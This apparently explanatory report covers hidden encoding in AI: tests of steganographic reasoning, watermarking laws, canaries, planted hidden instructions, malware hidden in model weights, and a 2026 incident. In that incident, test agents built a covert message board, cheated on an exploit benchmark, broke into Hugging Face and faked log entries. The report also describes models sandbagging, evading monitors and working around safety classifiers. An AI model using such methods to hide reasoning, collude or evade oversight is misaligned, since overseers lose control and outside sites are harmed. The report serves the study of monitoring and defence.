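In that case, the ordinary question was a packing problem. The model had to fill a bag with the most valuable set of items within a weight limit, by trying many arbitrary combinations and keeping the best. It could hide values in the combinations it chose to try, because no particular combination was required.

Given only instructions and examples, GPT-5.5 correctly hid all 24 values in a sequence. It gave the right final value 92 percent of the time. Without written working, it was right 46 percent of the time, about the same as guessing. The other eight models failed. Under reinforcement learning, Qwen3.6-35B mastered a nine-value version in about twenty training steps, after failing to learn a five-value version with ordinary questions.

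In an ordinary answer, every word has to make sense, and a model may not manage that while also doing a hidden calculation. The packing problem removes the first demand because its choices are arbitrary and need no thought, so the model can use that computation for the hidden task. In theory, the amount of freedom in a text determines how much it can hide, but hidden reasoning also seems to depend on how much work it takes to produce the cover text.

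This is relevant to agents, which make many choices that hardly matter, such as what to name a variable in a program. Schulz and his coauthors recommend that monitors pay particular attention to such choices.

In another version of the packing experiment, closer to how developers train models, the researchers rewarded only the correct final value, not the hidden intermediate values. Qwen3.6-35B learned nothing. A Qwen model with 397 billion parameters got every final value right by training step 30. It also learned to hide the intermediate values correctly, because they helped it reach the answer. The prompt gave it the code, so it did not have to invent one, and its text still looked fairly suspicious when training ended.

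Even in this favorable setting, the hidden task was only to follow one number that is always either 0 or 1. Planning a way around a company's security takes far more reasoning, and nobody has shown that a model could hide reasoning that complex.

### What developers report

AI companies have begun to publish related tests of their own models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that, according to current evaluations, Astra cannot hide the reasoning it needs in ordinary, unrelated text. OpenAI infers that Astra's ability to evade monitors may be largely limited to tasks it can do without a chain of thought.

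But that category is growing. Astra can do much more without written reasoning than earlier models could. OpenAI cites tests by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, which suggest that the tasks Astra can handle this way may have become about ten times longer, measured by how long they would take a person.

Astra also has more control than GPT-5.6 Sol over what it writes in its chain of thought. Forkast, a news site, reports controllability scores of 60.9 percent for Astra and 16.1 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI has not found the cause. It is fairly confident that training did not directly score the chain of thought to any significant extent, but Astra's control increased during reinforcement learning.

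Anthropic tested Claude Mythos Preview for encoded reasoning by replacing the model's written reasoning on math problems with a paraphrase. If the exact wording had carried hidden information, the paraphrase should have destroyed some of it and made the model worse at math. Performance did not drop, so Anthropic concludes that the model does not rely on information in its reasoning text that people can't read, at least for math.

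The same assessment looked at filler, such as a repeated "1 2 3", in place of reasoning. Filler helps the model a little, as meaningless dots did in earlier research, but the extra calculations have to run almost entirely in parallel, whereas ordinary reasoning can build each step on the last. If a model's text helps it no more than filler would, the model is not using that text for encoded reasoning.

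On this basis, Anthropic expects that if a leading model's text does not legibly discuss a topic, the model has not worked through that topic in many successive steps. This should make the model less capable of doing complicated things secretly than openly. Anthropic still does not trust any leading model to describe its reasoning completely.

Anthropic treats keeping a secret as a separate ability. A model that can do a hidden task without writing about it may still accidentally reveal something about it. In one test, Anthropic gave models a password they were never to reveal and had another AI system try to extract it. None of its recent models reliably kept the password secret over a long conversation.

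Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of the same model, describes Mythos 5.1 as one of the most capable models Anthropic has tested at controlling its written reasoning and completing secret side tasks. In one set of simulations, the model completed a harmful side task without detection 16 to 17 percent of the time, even though the monitor could read its reasoning. Its results were almost the same with reasoning switched off, so it had little need to write down its plans, encoded or not. As with the reward hacking in the previous section, the model hid its plans by omission rather than steganography.

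### Ability and inclination

In almost all of these tests, researchers told or trained the model to hide something, so the results show little about whether it would do so unasked. Claude models often refused to attempt steganographic messaging or reasoning, which is some evidence about their inclination, and Schulz and his coauthors left them out of most of the tests that relied on instructions. The packing problem did not trigger refusals, so Claude Sonnet 5 took that test and failed.

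A failure is harder to interpret, because a model might fail on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. OpenAI found that Astra could sandbag undetected when told to. Its finding that Astra cannot reason steganographically therefore assumes that the model tried. Training a model on the task reduces this problem, because training rewards success.

Schulz and his coauthors write that nobody has observed steganographic reasoning in a production model. OpenAI has seen no evidence of it in Astra. Anthropic monitored its own staff's use of Mythos 5.1 and found no long-running deception or evasion of oversight. It did find that in fewer than 0.01 percent of monitored outputs, the model worked around safety classifiers or broken permission checks, or started other agents with such checks disabled. The model did this to finish the user's task, not to pursue a goal of its own.

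Anwar and colleagues see the odd vocabulary in o3's chain of thought as a reason to study steganographic reasoning more urgently. But any reader could see that the words were odd, so they would be at most encoded reasoning, not steganographic reasoning.

The lack of sightings is weak evidence on its own, because well-hidden reasoning would also go unseen. It counts for more alongside tests in which models struggle to hide reasoning even with help. Schulz and his coauthors suggest three possible reasons why nobody has seen hidden reasoning: current training puts little direct pressure on models to hide their reasoning, models lack control over their chain of thought, or the skill is hard to learn.

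Astra's greater control weakens the second reason. The evidence for the third comes mostly from smaller models because the researchers could not afford large reinforcement learning runs on leading models, which they tested only with instructions and examples. Only the more capable model succeeded in the packing test with instructions and in the one that rewarded only the final value. The researchers have asked the safety teams at leading AI companies to try the same training on their own models.

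## How do people use hidden encoding in AI systems?

Language models have trouble hiding information in text as they write it, but people can use a program to hide it, and they did so long before chatbots. Scientific American's *Secret Messages Can Hide in AI-Generated Media* describes two such cases. On June 27, 2010, the FBI arrested ten Russian spies who lived as American professionals near New York and hid messages in the pixels of images on public websites. In the 1980s, after a series of leaks, British prime minister Margaret Thatcher allegedly had her ministers' word processors reprogrammed so that each left its own faint pattern in the spacing between words, which would identify the minister whose machine produced a leaked document.

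A hidden pattern doesn't show that anyone meant harm. The spies used hidden data to pass on secrets, but Thatcher supposedly used it to keep secrets from getting out. In AI output, the pattern may even be there because the law requires it.

### How a text watermark works

Google marks the text that its Gemini chatbot writes with a watermark called SynthID-Text. *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* (Dathathri, See and colleagues, 2024) explains the method. The model assigns probabilities to the possible next tokens as usual, and the watermark affects only how one of them is chosen. A program combines a secret key with the last few tokens (four in the paper's experiments) to give every token in the vocabulary a random-looking score of 0 or 1. In the simplest version, it draws two candidates according to the model's probabilities and keeps the one with the higher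 score, or picks one at random if the scores are equal.

Suppose the model is describing the weather, and "overcast" and "gray" each have a probability of 50 percent. If "gray" scores 1 and "overcast" scores 0, "gray" wins unless both draws are "overcast", so its chance rises to 75 percent. In another sentence the scores might be reversed, and its chance would fall to 25 percent. Averaged over all the possible scores, its chance is still 50 percent, so the watermark doesn't make "gray" more common overall.

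Anyone with the key can recalculate the scores of the words in a text without using the model. In unmarked text, the scores behave like coin tosses and average 0.5. In the example, the chosen words average 0.625. Detecting this difference reliably takes a long passage. Over 16 words, a marked text would typically have ten 1s and an unmarked text eight, but an unmarked text would have at least ten by chance about 23 percent of the time. Over 400 words, the typical counts are 250 and 200, and fewer than one in a million unmarked texts would reach 250.

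SynthID-Text gets more evidence of its watermark from each token by running a knockout tournament between candidate tokens, usually with 30 rounds in the experiments. Each round uses a different set of scores. Later rounds add less evidence because earlier ones have already narrowed the choice of tokens.

Predictable text has little room for a watermark or any other payload. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) gives the example of a sentence that calls Isaac Newton's most famous work *Principia*, where the next word has to be "Mathematica". Factual passages and computer code therefore carry less of a mark than a story would. Dathathri and colleagues add that larger, more advanced models tend to be more certain of their next word, which weakens the mark.

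Google tested whether readers noticed any loss of quality by sending a random share of Gemini queries to a watermarked model and comparing about 20 million marked and unmarked responses. Thumbs-up rates differed by 0.01 percent and thumbs-down rates by 0.02 percent, which could easily be chance. Some critics still argue that influencing a model's choice of words must make its writing worse. Kalina Bontcheva, who co-chaired the drafting of a European code of practice on marking, replied that quality suffers only in very short texts (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109*). The threshold discussed with major providers was 200 tokens, or roughly 150 words.

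### What a watermark proves

Anthropic has chosen a version of SynthID-Text to watermark text from new Claude models. The company says a detected watermark shows only that Claude was probably involved at some point, and can't distinguish text Claude wrote from text it heavily edited. If a person writes an essay and has Claude translate it, the translation carries a watermark because Claude chose every word. Proofreading can also trigger a detection, according to Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026), although Anthropic expects a handful of corrections may be too few to register.

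A missing watermark proves even less about where a text came from. The text may be too short for the watermark to be detected, or it may come from another company's model, which would use a different key. People can also run openly available models on their own computers, where nobody can easily make them apply a watermark.

Anthropic says its watermark contains nothing that identifies a user or a conversation. The company chose to leave this information out, though the technology could include it. Zamir's scheme also works through the random draw, and in his demonstration it hid the user's initials. Without the key, an outsider could not tell whether a mark carried identifying information.

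### The marking laws in late 2026

Article 50 of the EU AI Act requires providers of generative AI to mark synthetic audio, images, video and text in a machine-readable format, so that software can detect that they are artificial. The duty began on August 2, 2026, though the European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* says systems already on the market had until December 2 to meet it. Companies that don't comply can be fined up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Jarovsky (2026), in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*.

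Another law amended the Act in July 2026 and postponed its rules for high-risk systems to December 2027. The transparency duties went ahead anyway (Goodwin, *Not Delayed, Not Deferred*, 2026). National authorities share enforcement with the Commission's AI Office and, for EU institutions, the European Data Protection Supervisor (European Commission, *Safer and more transparent AI*, 2026).

The code of practice is voluntary and offers one way to comply with the European rule. Anthropic says it has around 190 signatories. Anthropic is applying its text watermark worldwide because it has no durable way to limit it to Europe, so the rule also affects text that people generate elsewhere. Anthropic labels image files with a signed note in the metadata, which isn't hidden because anyone with suitable software can read it.

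California's AI Transparency Act came into force on the same day as the European duty, according to CREATe, a copyright research center at the University of Glasgow. The state amended it almost immediately through SB 1000, which took effect on September 30. According to Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026), providers must now, where technically feasible, put a hidden disclosure in images, video and audio that their systems create or alter, except for minor changes such as cropping. The requirement does not cover text. The disclosure must convey the provider's name, the system and its version, the time and date, and a unique identifier, either directly or through a link. It must also be permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove.

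The original act covered only systems with more than a million monthly users. SB 1000 removed that threshold, so small providers now have the same duty if the public in California can use their systems. Providers must also offer a free tool that checks for the disclosure, but no longer have to give users the option of adding a visible label. Systems designed mainly as assistive technology are exempt until 2029.

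Because of these laws, anyone who searches a commercial model's images for a payload should expect to find hidden data even in normal output. They need to compare the images with a baseline of marked images rather than unmarked ones.

### Identifiers that trace a document

A company can also hide marks in its documents so that an AI service can detect when someone uploads them. In March 2023, Samsung employees pasted confidential source code into ChatGPT, and the company then banned generative AI services. Some malicious software also sends stolen documents to commercial language models to sort through them. Raz, Putrevu and colleagues (2026) tested a defense for both cases in *Safeguarding LLMs Against Misuse and AI-Driven Malware Using Steganographic Canaries*. The company puts a hidden identifier in certain documents, called canaries, and the AI service checks incoming text for these identifiers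 before passing it to the model.

The researchers compared two kinds of canary. For the first, they replaced or added characters in an existing document without visibly changing the text. For the second, a language model wrote a decoy document whose wording contained the identifier, and the researchers added character marks as a backup. The table shows how often the check recovered the identifier from 100 files of each kind.

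| What happened to the text first | Character marks only | Wording and character marks |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary handling, such as copying and pasting | 100% | 99% |
| Automatic clean-up of unusual characters | 100% | 99% |
| Deliberate stripping of hidden characters | 0% | 97% |
| Paraphrase by an AI model | 0% | 0% |

Deliberate stripping removed the character marks but not the marks in the wording. A paraphrase changed both. Adding one extra layer of character marks interfered with the wording and cut recovery after stripping from 97 percent to zero. The check produced no false alarms on 100 unmarked documents.

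In a simulated ransomware attack, the check also blocked the malicious program while it was still examining files, before it could encrypt any. These were all laboratory tests. The defense needs the AI service to cooperate, and it can't stop a thief who runs a model on a private computer.

### Private messages under censorship

A government that bans encrypted messages can punish people just for sending one, so steganography is more useful to a dissident than encryption alone. Schroeder de Witt told Quanta Magazine, in the article that Scientific American reprinted, that a messaging app add-on might use his team's coupling method. The add-on would use a language model to turn the dissident's encrypted message into ordinary-looking text, and a recipient abroad would recover the message with a matching program. He presented this as a future use, and the article gives no example of anyone relying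 on it.

Jessica Fridrich, who studies how to hide and detect data in digital media, told Quanta that "everything depends on what will be typical". As AI-written text becomes more common, it should provide better cover for hidden messages from both dissidents and criminals.

### Instructions and programs hidden from people

People also plant instructions that a model can read but a person can't see, such as white text on a document's white background. Someone who opens the document sees nothing unusual, but software that extracts the text passes the hidden words to the model, which may treat them as a command. The sender and the model need no shared key, because the words are hidden only in the version displayed to the person.

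In July 2025, Nikkei Asia reported that 17 research papers from 14 institutions contained hidden instructions telling AI systems to review them favorably. One co-author defended the instruction as a countermeasure against lazy reviewers who used AI. That may have been the motive, but the instruction would also benefit the author if it worked.

Hidden instructions can do more damage when a model has access to private information. Raz and colleagues cite a demonstration by Kai Greshake and colleagues that instructions embedded in outside material could make an application leak its user's data. Such instructions might also spread from one agent to another.

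People can also hide data in model files. Developers often download models published by strangers, and each file contains millions or billions of weights. Changing many of these weights slightly may hardly affect how well the model works, so they can be used to store other data. In SRI's *A new security threat to AI models*, the computer scientist Briland Hitaj describes MaleficNet, a project in which he and his coauthors hid malware in the weights of several kinds of neural network. The models performed their normal tasks with little or no loss of performance, and the malware detectors and statistical tests that the researchers tried did not find the malware.

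MaleficNet was a laboratory demonstration, and SRI reports no attacks that used it. Software stored this way does nothing until another program extracts and runs it, so a developer who misses it in the file may still catch it when it starts.

Someone could also alter a model to reveal what its users tell it. *TrojanStego*, a 2025 study by Dominik Meier and colleagues, showed in the laboratory that such a model could leak private data through ordinary-looking answers.

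### One meaningful text inside another

Norelli and Bronstein (2025) showed in *LLMs can hide text in other text of the same length* that a language model can hide a message in a cover text no longer than the message itself. Earlier methods needed much longer covers. In their main example, they hid a text accusing Julius Caesar of destroying the Roman Republic, once in a recipe for roast boar and once in a speech praising Caesar, each with the same number of tokens as the original. Someone with the key can recover the original exactly. A model with 8 billion parameters, small by current standards, is enough, and a laptop can hide or recover a paragraph in seconds. The paper appeared at ICLR 2026, a leading machine learning conference (Project CETI, *When Text Hides Text*, 2026).

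To measure how natural the results looked, Norelli and Bronstein took 1,000 real Reddit posts, cut each to 85 tokens and had the language model Llama 3 estimate how probable each one was. They then chose three of the posts and generated 100 new texts to hide each one, so that every new text contained a whole hidden post. The new texts' probabilities fell within the range of the real posts' probabilities, so probability alone would not have made them stand out.

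On average, though, the cover texts were less probable than the posts they concealed. Comparing the two texts' probabilities under a language model was usually enough to identify the original, and the same gap appeared under a different model, but an observer would normally have only the cover. Unlike Zamir's scheme, the method doesn't preserve the model's usual distribution of text, and some covers read badly. The speech in praise of Caesar includes the sentence "He should in no way been killed." A payload that is hard for the model to predict, such as a random string, produces gibberish. As with the coupling method, the receiver also needs the sender's model.

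A wrong key can produce a different but believable message. Someone pressured to reveal the key could therefore hand over a false one, and an investigator who extracted a sensible message could not be sure that the sender had hidden it. Norelli and Bronstein also warn that a company could use the method to deliver answers that its public chatbot appears to refuse.

They argue more broadly that readers can no longer infer from a coherent text that someone meant something by it. The boar recipe is coherent, but nobody meant to explain how to cook a boar, and the accusation against Caesar constrained the choice of every word. They compare it with a speech that the Roman historian Tacitus attributed to Calgacus, a chieftain who may never have existed. Readers still value the speech because they trust that Tacitus was making a point about Rome. On this view, a hallucination, the usual term for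 a model's confident falsehood, is better understood as text with no intention behind it, whether or not it is true.

They extend the argument to ordinary chatbot replies. A model always has to continue from whichever word the random draw produces, so a hidden message only replaces one arbitrary constraint with another.

But a constraint doesn't rule out intention. Georges Perec wrote a whole novel without the letter "e", and he could still choose words that both obeyed his rule and said what he wanted. Norelli and Bronstein mention the novel too, but they take readers' unease about it as support for their view. A person who asks a chatbot for an email, reads it and sends it also means what it says, even though chance influenced the wording. And whoever made the boar recipe did so to conceal the accusation.

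The experiment supports the narrower conclusion that a reader can't infer a text's purpose from the fact that it makes sense. This was already true of the prisoners' letters in Simmons's story, but the prisoners had to compose them with care, while a language model can now produce a cover text on almost any subject in seconds.

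## How could an AI agent run without its developers noticing?

Text can't act by itself, so a full set of instructions for an AI system hidden in a recipe would have no effect until another system recovered and followed it. To pursue a task, an agent needs a model, a program that carries out the actions the model chooses, and a computer to run both. An output can therefore "contain an agent" only by containing something that would lead another system to act as that agent.

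An AI agent could run without its developers noticing in three main ways. In the simplest, a model's output contains instructions that another model reads and follows. The instructions can be short because the second model already has the necessary abilities, and whoever runs it supplies the computer and the tools. But that model has to come across the instructions, understand them and act on them.

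A model's output can also pass on a trait to another model trained on it, as in subliminal learning. A developer would have to train a suitable model on the output, and someone would then have to run that model as an agent. The new model might inherit a tendency to hack, but not information about what the first model had been working on.

A file can hide program code or a model's weights, but another program has to extract and run them, as with MaleficNet's malware. A short hidden program could send requests to a model that a company already offers online, if it had an account there. A complete hidden model wouldn't need an account, but it would take up far more room in the file and need a powerful computer to run.

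### How much text would it take?

An average English word takes up about six characters, including the space after it, and computers usually store a character as 8 bits, so a 100-word instruction is about 4,800 bits long. A model with 10 billion parameters, stored at 4 bits each, is 40 billion bits long. The table assumes ordinary text can carry 1 hidden bit per token.

| Hidden content | Size in bits | Ordinary text needed |
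|---|---|---|
| 100-word instruction | 4,800 | 4,800 tokens (about 3,600 words) |
| Program of 5 kilobytes | 40,000 | 40,000 tokens (about 30,000 words) |
| Model with 10 billion parameters | 40 billion | 40 billion tokens (about 30 billion words) |

Hiding the model would take more than eight million times as much text as hiding the instruction. At 100 tokens a second, one AI system would take almost 13 years to write that much. A thousand copies could do it in five days, so the amount of text doesn't make this impossible. But a receiver would have to collect every piece and put them in order. Other media can hold more hidden data. The speech generator that Schroeder de Witt and colleagues tested could hide the model in about 55 days of audio. Anyone with enough access to arrange this would probably find it easier to copy the model's file.

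The amount of text needed to hide a 100-word instruction depends on the method. Norelli and Bronstein hid messages in cover texts of the same length, so the instruction would need only about 130 tokens. Zamir's demonstration hid 10 bits in about 150 words, and at that rate the instruction would need 72,000 words, the length of a novel. An agent could write even that much during a long task.

Hidden instructions are therefore far more plausible than a hidden model, but an agent can find them only if it knows that they are there and how to decode them. Otherwise, it will normally respond to the text's innocent meaning. Even when researchers supplied the rule, Claude Haiku 4.5 missed nearly all the messages that Gemini had hidden in patterns of its own. Instructions in plain words avoid this problem, but they have to be somewhere people don't look.

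### Text that spreads between models

In *Here Comes the AI Worm* (2024), Stav Cohen, Ron Bitton and Ben Nassi showed in laboratory tests that plain instructions can spread from one AI assistant to another. An email assistant reads the instructions and includes them in a message it sends, and the assistant that receives the message does the same. The instructions contain no model or program, because each assistant supplies both. They can spread only among assistants that read incoming messages and send replies without a person checking them.

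*The Rise of Parasitic AI*, a 2025 essay by Adele Lopez, describes a slower kind of spread, in which people did the copying. Lopez examined Reddit accounts whose owners had held long conversations with a chatbot, most often ChatGPT running GPT-4o. The chatbot had taken on a persona, often one that spoke mystically, and the users posted texts it had written. Some of these texts were prompts meant to bring out a similar persona in other people's chatbots. Others were meant to end up in the training data of later models.

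It is hard to tell from such posts whether the idea of spreading the text first came from the model or the user, because a chatbot that tends to agree with its user will encourage someone who already wants to start a movement. Lopez also looked for accounts that fitted the pattern, so the collection can't show how common the pattern was. Selection could explain some of the spread without any plan. If a chatbot produces thousands of different texts and a few happen to make people want to share them, others will see those few.

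### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models and data. OpenAI let two researchers from METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, examine the agents' records. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes what they found.

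The agents were taking a test called ExploitGym, which measures how well a model can exploit flaws in software. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and meant to keep them isolated from one another. Some of the tasks were probably impossible. OpenAI reports that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any model, and these made up 93 percent of the tasks the agents later discussed.

On July 8, an agent that had decided its task was impossible left a request for help in an internal service that OpenAI had not intended for messages. Within three hours, 53 agents were using it as a message board. By July 13, about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them had joined the attack on Hugging Face. They seem to have been looking mainly for information about how OpenAI scored the test, so they could pass by cheating.

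The agent that started the board later gave its notes to a newer agent, which had the same task and more computing time left. The newer agent then sent hundreds of assignments to others. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had received work traceable to the newer agent. Wijk and colleagues think that agents may have treated requests on the board as instructions. A file of notes was enough for another agent to continue the project, so no agent had to copy its model anywhere.

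Training also played a part. Agents had used an earlier message board since May, and the main model behind the July attack had been in training while that board existed. OpenAI found that training had sometimes rewarded agents for using improvised channels, which probably made the idea of a message board more obvious to them. OpenAI erased the board on July 6 when it replaced the service, but that could not remove a habit already in the model's weights, and agents had a new board two days later.

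### Were the messages encoded?

Most of the messages were in abbreviated English. The first one on the main board asked for help with a flaw that had "no consumer", meaning no other part of the program used its result, and ended with "seek idea". Wijk and colleagues found many messages hard to understand without their context, yet other agents often seemed to understand them immediately. This may be because the agents were copies of the same or similar models working on similar tasks, though this shared background did not make the messages secret.

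The agents encoded each file as a string of letters and digits and split it into pieces that would fit on the board. This is a standard way to send files as text, and anyone can reverse it. The investigators decoded 4,489 of the 5,855 files they identified, and many of the others were damaged or incomplete.

On July 13, some agents began signing their messages digitally after one agent accidentally impersonated another. A digital signature lets readers check who wrote a message but doesn't hide its contents. The investigators counted 429 signed messages. OpenAI adds that agents encrypted some of the data they took from Hugging Face before storing it on public pages, where anyone could see the files but not read them.

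The board was a covert channel, and one agent called it "a covert mailbox" in its reasoning. But the messages weren't steganography, because anyone who opened the board could see that agents were writing to each other. The same part of the service held another 18.8 million entries, and a check found that these did not look like intentional communication. The check can't rule out steganography, since a well-disguised message would not look like intentional communication either. Still, agents that discussed their cheating so openly had little reason to disguise anything.

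### Why OpenAI did not stop it sooner

Some OpenAI staff knew about the message boards well before the attack. The dates come mainly from OpenAI's own report.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| May 12 | An agent leaves the first known note on the earlier board, asking for a missing file. |
| May 26 | Around this date, an internal team sees an agent using the board and others reaching the internet without permission. |
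| June 27 | A security alert leads staff to the board, but on-call staff advise that the test can continue. |
| July 5 | After an outage, OpenAI discovers that agents have taken control of the service and shuts it down. |
| July 8 | Agents start new boards, a day after the tests resume. |
| July 11–13 | Agents break into Hugging Face. |
| July 16 | Hugging Face announces the break-in. |
| July 19 | Another security alert prompts OpenAI to investigate. |
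| July 20 | OpenAI finds Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and connects the two events. |

The agents did little to hide from people. They discussed the cheating openly in their chains of thought, but OpenAI had focused its monitoring of such reasoning on agents that wrote code for the company, not on research tests like ExploitGym. No agent reported the attack, though a search of all the transcripts found between three and six that considered alerting a person.

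The staff who saw parts of the activity also did not recognize how serious it was. The people who investigated the June alert knew that agents were using a message board. But when the leaders of incident response allowed testing to resume in July, they did not know about the board or what communication between agents could lead to.

OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. That is plausible, since the agents acted so openly. But OpenAI expanded the monitoring after it knew what these agents had done, and the next group may act differently.

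The outside investigation had limits too. OpenAI restricted it to the period from June 26 to July 13, and nearly all the transcripts the investigators reviewed dated from July 7 or later. OpenAI could also remove confidential information from the published version. The investigators could not question the main model involved. They had six days on site and more than 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol for much of the reading. About 5 percent of the agents in the incident ran on the same model. Wijk and colleagues found that it often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading, and say they might not have noticed if it had lied to them.

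### Effects bigger than developers expect

*TASRA* (Critch and Russell, 2023), a classification of large-scale risks from AI, includes a category for effects that turn out bigger than developers expected. In its example, a chatbot persuades someone to spend a lunch break in Central Park. One person has a pleasant walk, but if a million copies persuade a million people, the park is terribly crowded. The advice is the same in both cases, so testing a single copy would not reveal the problem.

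Rare behavior also becomes likely when many agents are running. Suppose one agent in 10,000 finds a way to leave messages for others. A developer who tests 100 agents has about a 1 percent chance of seeing this. With 30,000 agents, there is a 95 percent chance that at least one finds a way, and the others then only have to find the messages.

Because there were many agents, they could also do things that a single agent could not have done. Some that had little computing time left, or believed they had already failed, volunteered for experiments that could ruin their own results, and shared what they learned with the rest.

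Critch and Russell suggest that an AI system should act more cautiously when many copies of it are running. Each copy would need to know roughly how many others there are, which requires some communication, perhaps through human overseers. In the Hugging Face incident, the agents discovered one another without an overseer, and this seems to have made some of them less cautious. One recognized that the attack was outside its task but reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." An overseer who tells agents about other copies can also tell them what they are allowed to do together.

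A person reading about one agent at a time would also struggle to see what a large group is doing. In a LessWrong discussion of the METR report, *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior reasoning*, one commenter worries about this more than about steganography. An employee might receive alerts about thousands of agents and see only summaries written by other models. Each agent's work could look acceptable even if the group was doing something harmful.

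### Agents that outsiders found

*OpenAI’s rogue AI agents used universities, wikis, and text‑sharing sites* (Nolan, 2026) reported in September 2026 that researchers had found traces of OpenAI agents on at least 12 websites besides the main message board. Agents had used a German-language wiki to exchange help with cheating on tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Used At Least 10 More Sites For Unauthorized Communications* (2026). OpenAI responded that its own review had so far found no activity matching the Hugging Face incident (Geo News, *OpenAI's rogue agents used at least 10 more sites for unauthorised comms*, 2026).

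In *Early rogue AI agent activity and attempts to hack found on urlquery.net*, Cable, Chiu and colleagues (2026) studied the records of a public web security service. They found about 30,000 requests between November 2025 and September 2026 that may have come from agents. The evidence of agent activity goes back to at least March 6, 2026, two months before the earliest incident that others had reported. On three occasions, agents tried to hack data publishers, including an Australian government website. The researchers linked at least some of the activity to groups of agents that others had already attributed to OpenAI, but it is unclear who ran the rest.

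Asymmetric Security, a security company, followed this up with a 48-hour investigation that used only public data. Majid, Sosnoski and colleagues (2026) report in *Rogue Agents Investigation*, published on October 1, that agents got into staging environments (test versions of websites). Agents also probed a wider set of sites, including those of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Mayo Clinic.

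The agents' original tasks may have been harmless. They searched for health, trade and university statistics, possibly as part of a test, and looked for ways around their restrictions when they could not get the data. On June 21, an agent asked on a wiki for prescription figures from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. Cable and colleagues date the attempt to hack that institute to June 20–21. The shared target and dates suggest that the activity on the two sites was connected, but they don't show who was running the agents.

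Public records did not show whether the agents obtained sensitive data, because some had been erased or were inaccessible. David Duvenaud, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, said that groups of OpenAI agents had attacked other companies in incidents that OpenAI never disclosed (Santos Paulo, 2026, *‘Oh my god!’: 1,206 AIs built their own secret chatroom*).

### Identifiers, logs and records of who started whom

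These investigators had to work out where agents came from by comparing dates, tasks and habits. In *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024), Alan Chan and colleagues proposed attaching an identifier to an agent's requests, showing which agent was making them and who was responsible for it. A website that noticed an attack could then contact that person or company directly. Chan and colleagues also proposed monitoring agents in real time and keeping logs of what they do.

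Identifiers work only if agents can't remove them or use someone else's. In the Hugging Face incident, agents used other people's credentials they had found online, so a website's records could have pointed to the wrong person. Digital signatures would make identifiers harder to fake, but only if someone checks the signatures. On the message board, one agent acted on a signed message without verifying the signature. People who run openly available models on their own computers could also leave identifiers out, unless websites refused to deal with agents that had none.

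A developer can also record which agent started which. Suppose a person starts agent A, which starts B and C, and C starts 20 more. If one of those 20 attacks a website, the record leads back through C and A to the person responsible. It also shows which 22 other agents the developer may need to stop.

That record would have been less useful in July, because OpenAI had launched the agents separately and they met on the message board. A family tree would not have shown which ones were working together. Wijk and colleagues had to match messages with the agents that wrote and read them. A developer would need to record communication between agents, as well as their origins, to notice such a group while it is active.

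Developers also have to keep logs where agents can't change them. Wijk and colleagues found small faked entries in about 7 percent of the transcripts they examined. OpenAI, however, says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see. Reading the logs is also expensive. The investigators used about $400,000 worth of computing, or roughly $300 per transcript, and could not check most of the analysis by hand.

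OpenAI plans to monitor the reasoning of every agent with access to tools. It aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. If they can't establish within another 30 minutes that it was a false alarm, they are expected to pause the work. OpenAI is also developing a way to stop all agents of a particular type at once, and its new rules for reporting problems will specifically cover unauthorized coordination between agents. These measures address the failure in June, when staff saw the message board and let the test continue.

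Other proposals would make more of this information available outside the company. METR wants AI companies to keep systematic records of misbehavior and let independent researchers investigate or review the most serious cases, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*. OpenAI has since published a framework for tracking and disclosing such incidents. In 2023, Critch and Russell suggested that companies produce auditable reports on their use of computing and communications. Such a report could reveal a sudden rise in traffic between agents that were supposed to be isolated, even if the auditor could not read the messages.

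Even a complete log might not reveal messages that agents had hidden in ordinary work, such as the comments in a program.

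## Can hidden content be found or removed by examining the output?

Developers with a complete log still have to work out whether it contains hidden content. They can compare the output with examples that contain none, or ask a second model whether the output looks suspicious. They can also skip detection and alter every output to try to destroy any hidden content.

### Comparing a suspect image with clean ones

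In classical steganalysis, an analyst first gathers clean examples as a reference distribution, then usually hides data in copies of them to make a second set. The analyst measures features that hiding data tends to disturb, such as how closely neighboring pixels resemble each other, and trains a program to tell the two sets apart by those measurements. The program then applies the same test to the suspect file.

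Trained detectors can find hidden content very accurately under the right conditions. In *Tackle CSM in JPEG Steganalysis with Data Adaptation*, Abecidan, Itier and colleagues (2026) tested detectors on photographs by three Flickr users, one with a Sony camera, one with a Nikon and one with a Canon. The detectors were wrong about only 1 to 3 percent of images when they had trained on the same user's photographs and the same hiding method, and when each altered image held a large payload.

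The researchers then trained detectors on other photographs, which they had compressed with the same JPEG settings but had not edited in the same way. The error rate rose to 38 percent for the Sony images, 33 percent for the Nikon and 46 percent for the Canon. Guessing would give 50 percent. Ordinary editing explains much of the increase. Noise reduction makes neighboring pixels more alike, while sharpening exaggerates their differences. A payload also changes these small differences, so a detector trained on photographs that were not edited in the same way can confuse the effects of editing with those of a payload.

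Abecidan and colleagues reduced the problem with a program that learned to imitate a user's editing from 500 of that user's photographs, without labels showing which ones had payloads. They used it to edit clean photographs in the same style and trained new detectors on the results. The new detectors' error rates came within 6 to 9 percentage points of the original detectors' rates for the Sony and Nikon images, but were still 24 to 27 points higher for the Canon images.

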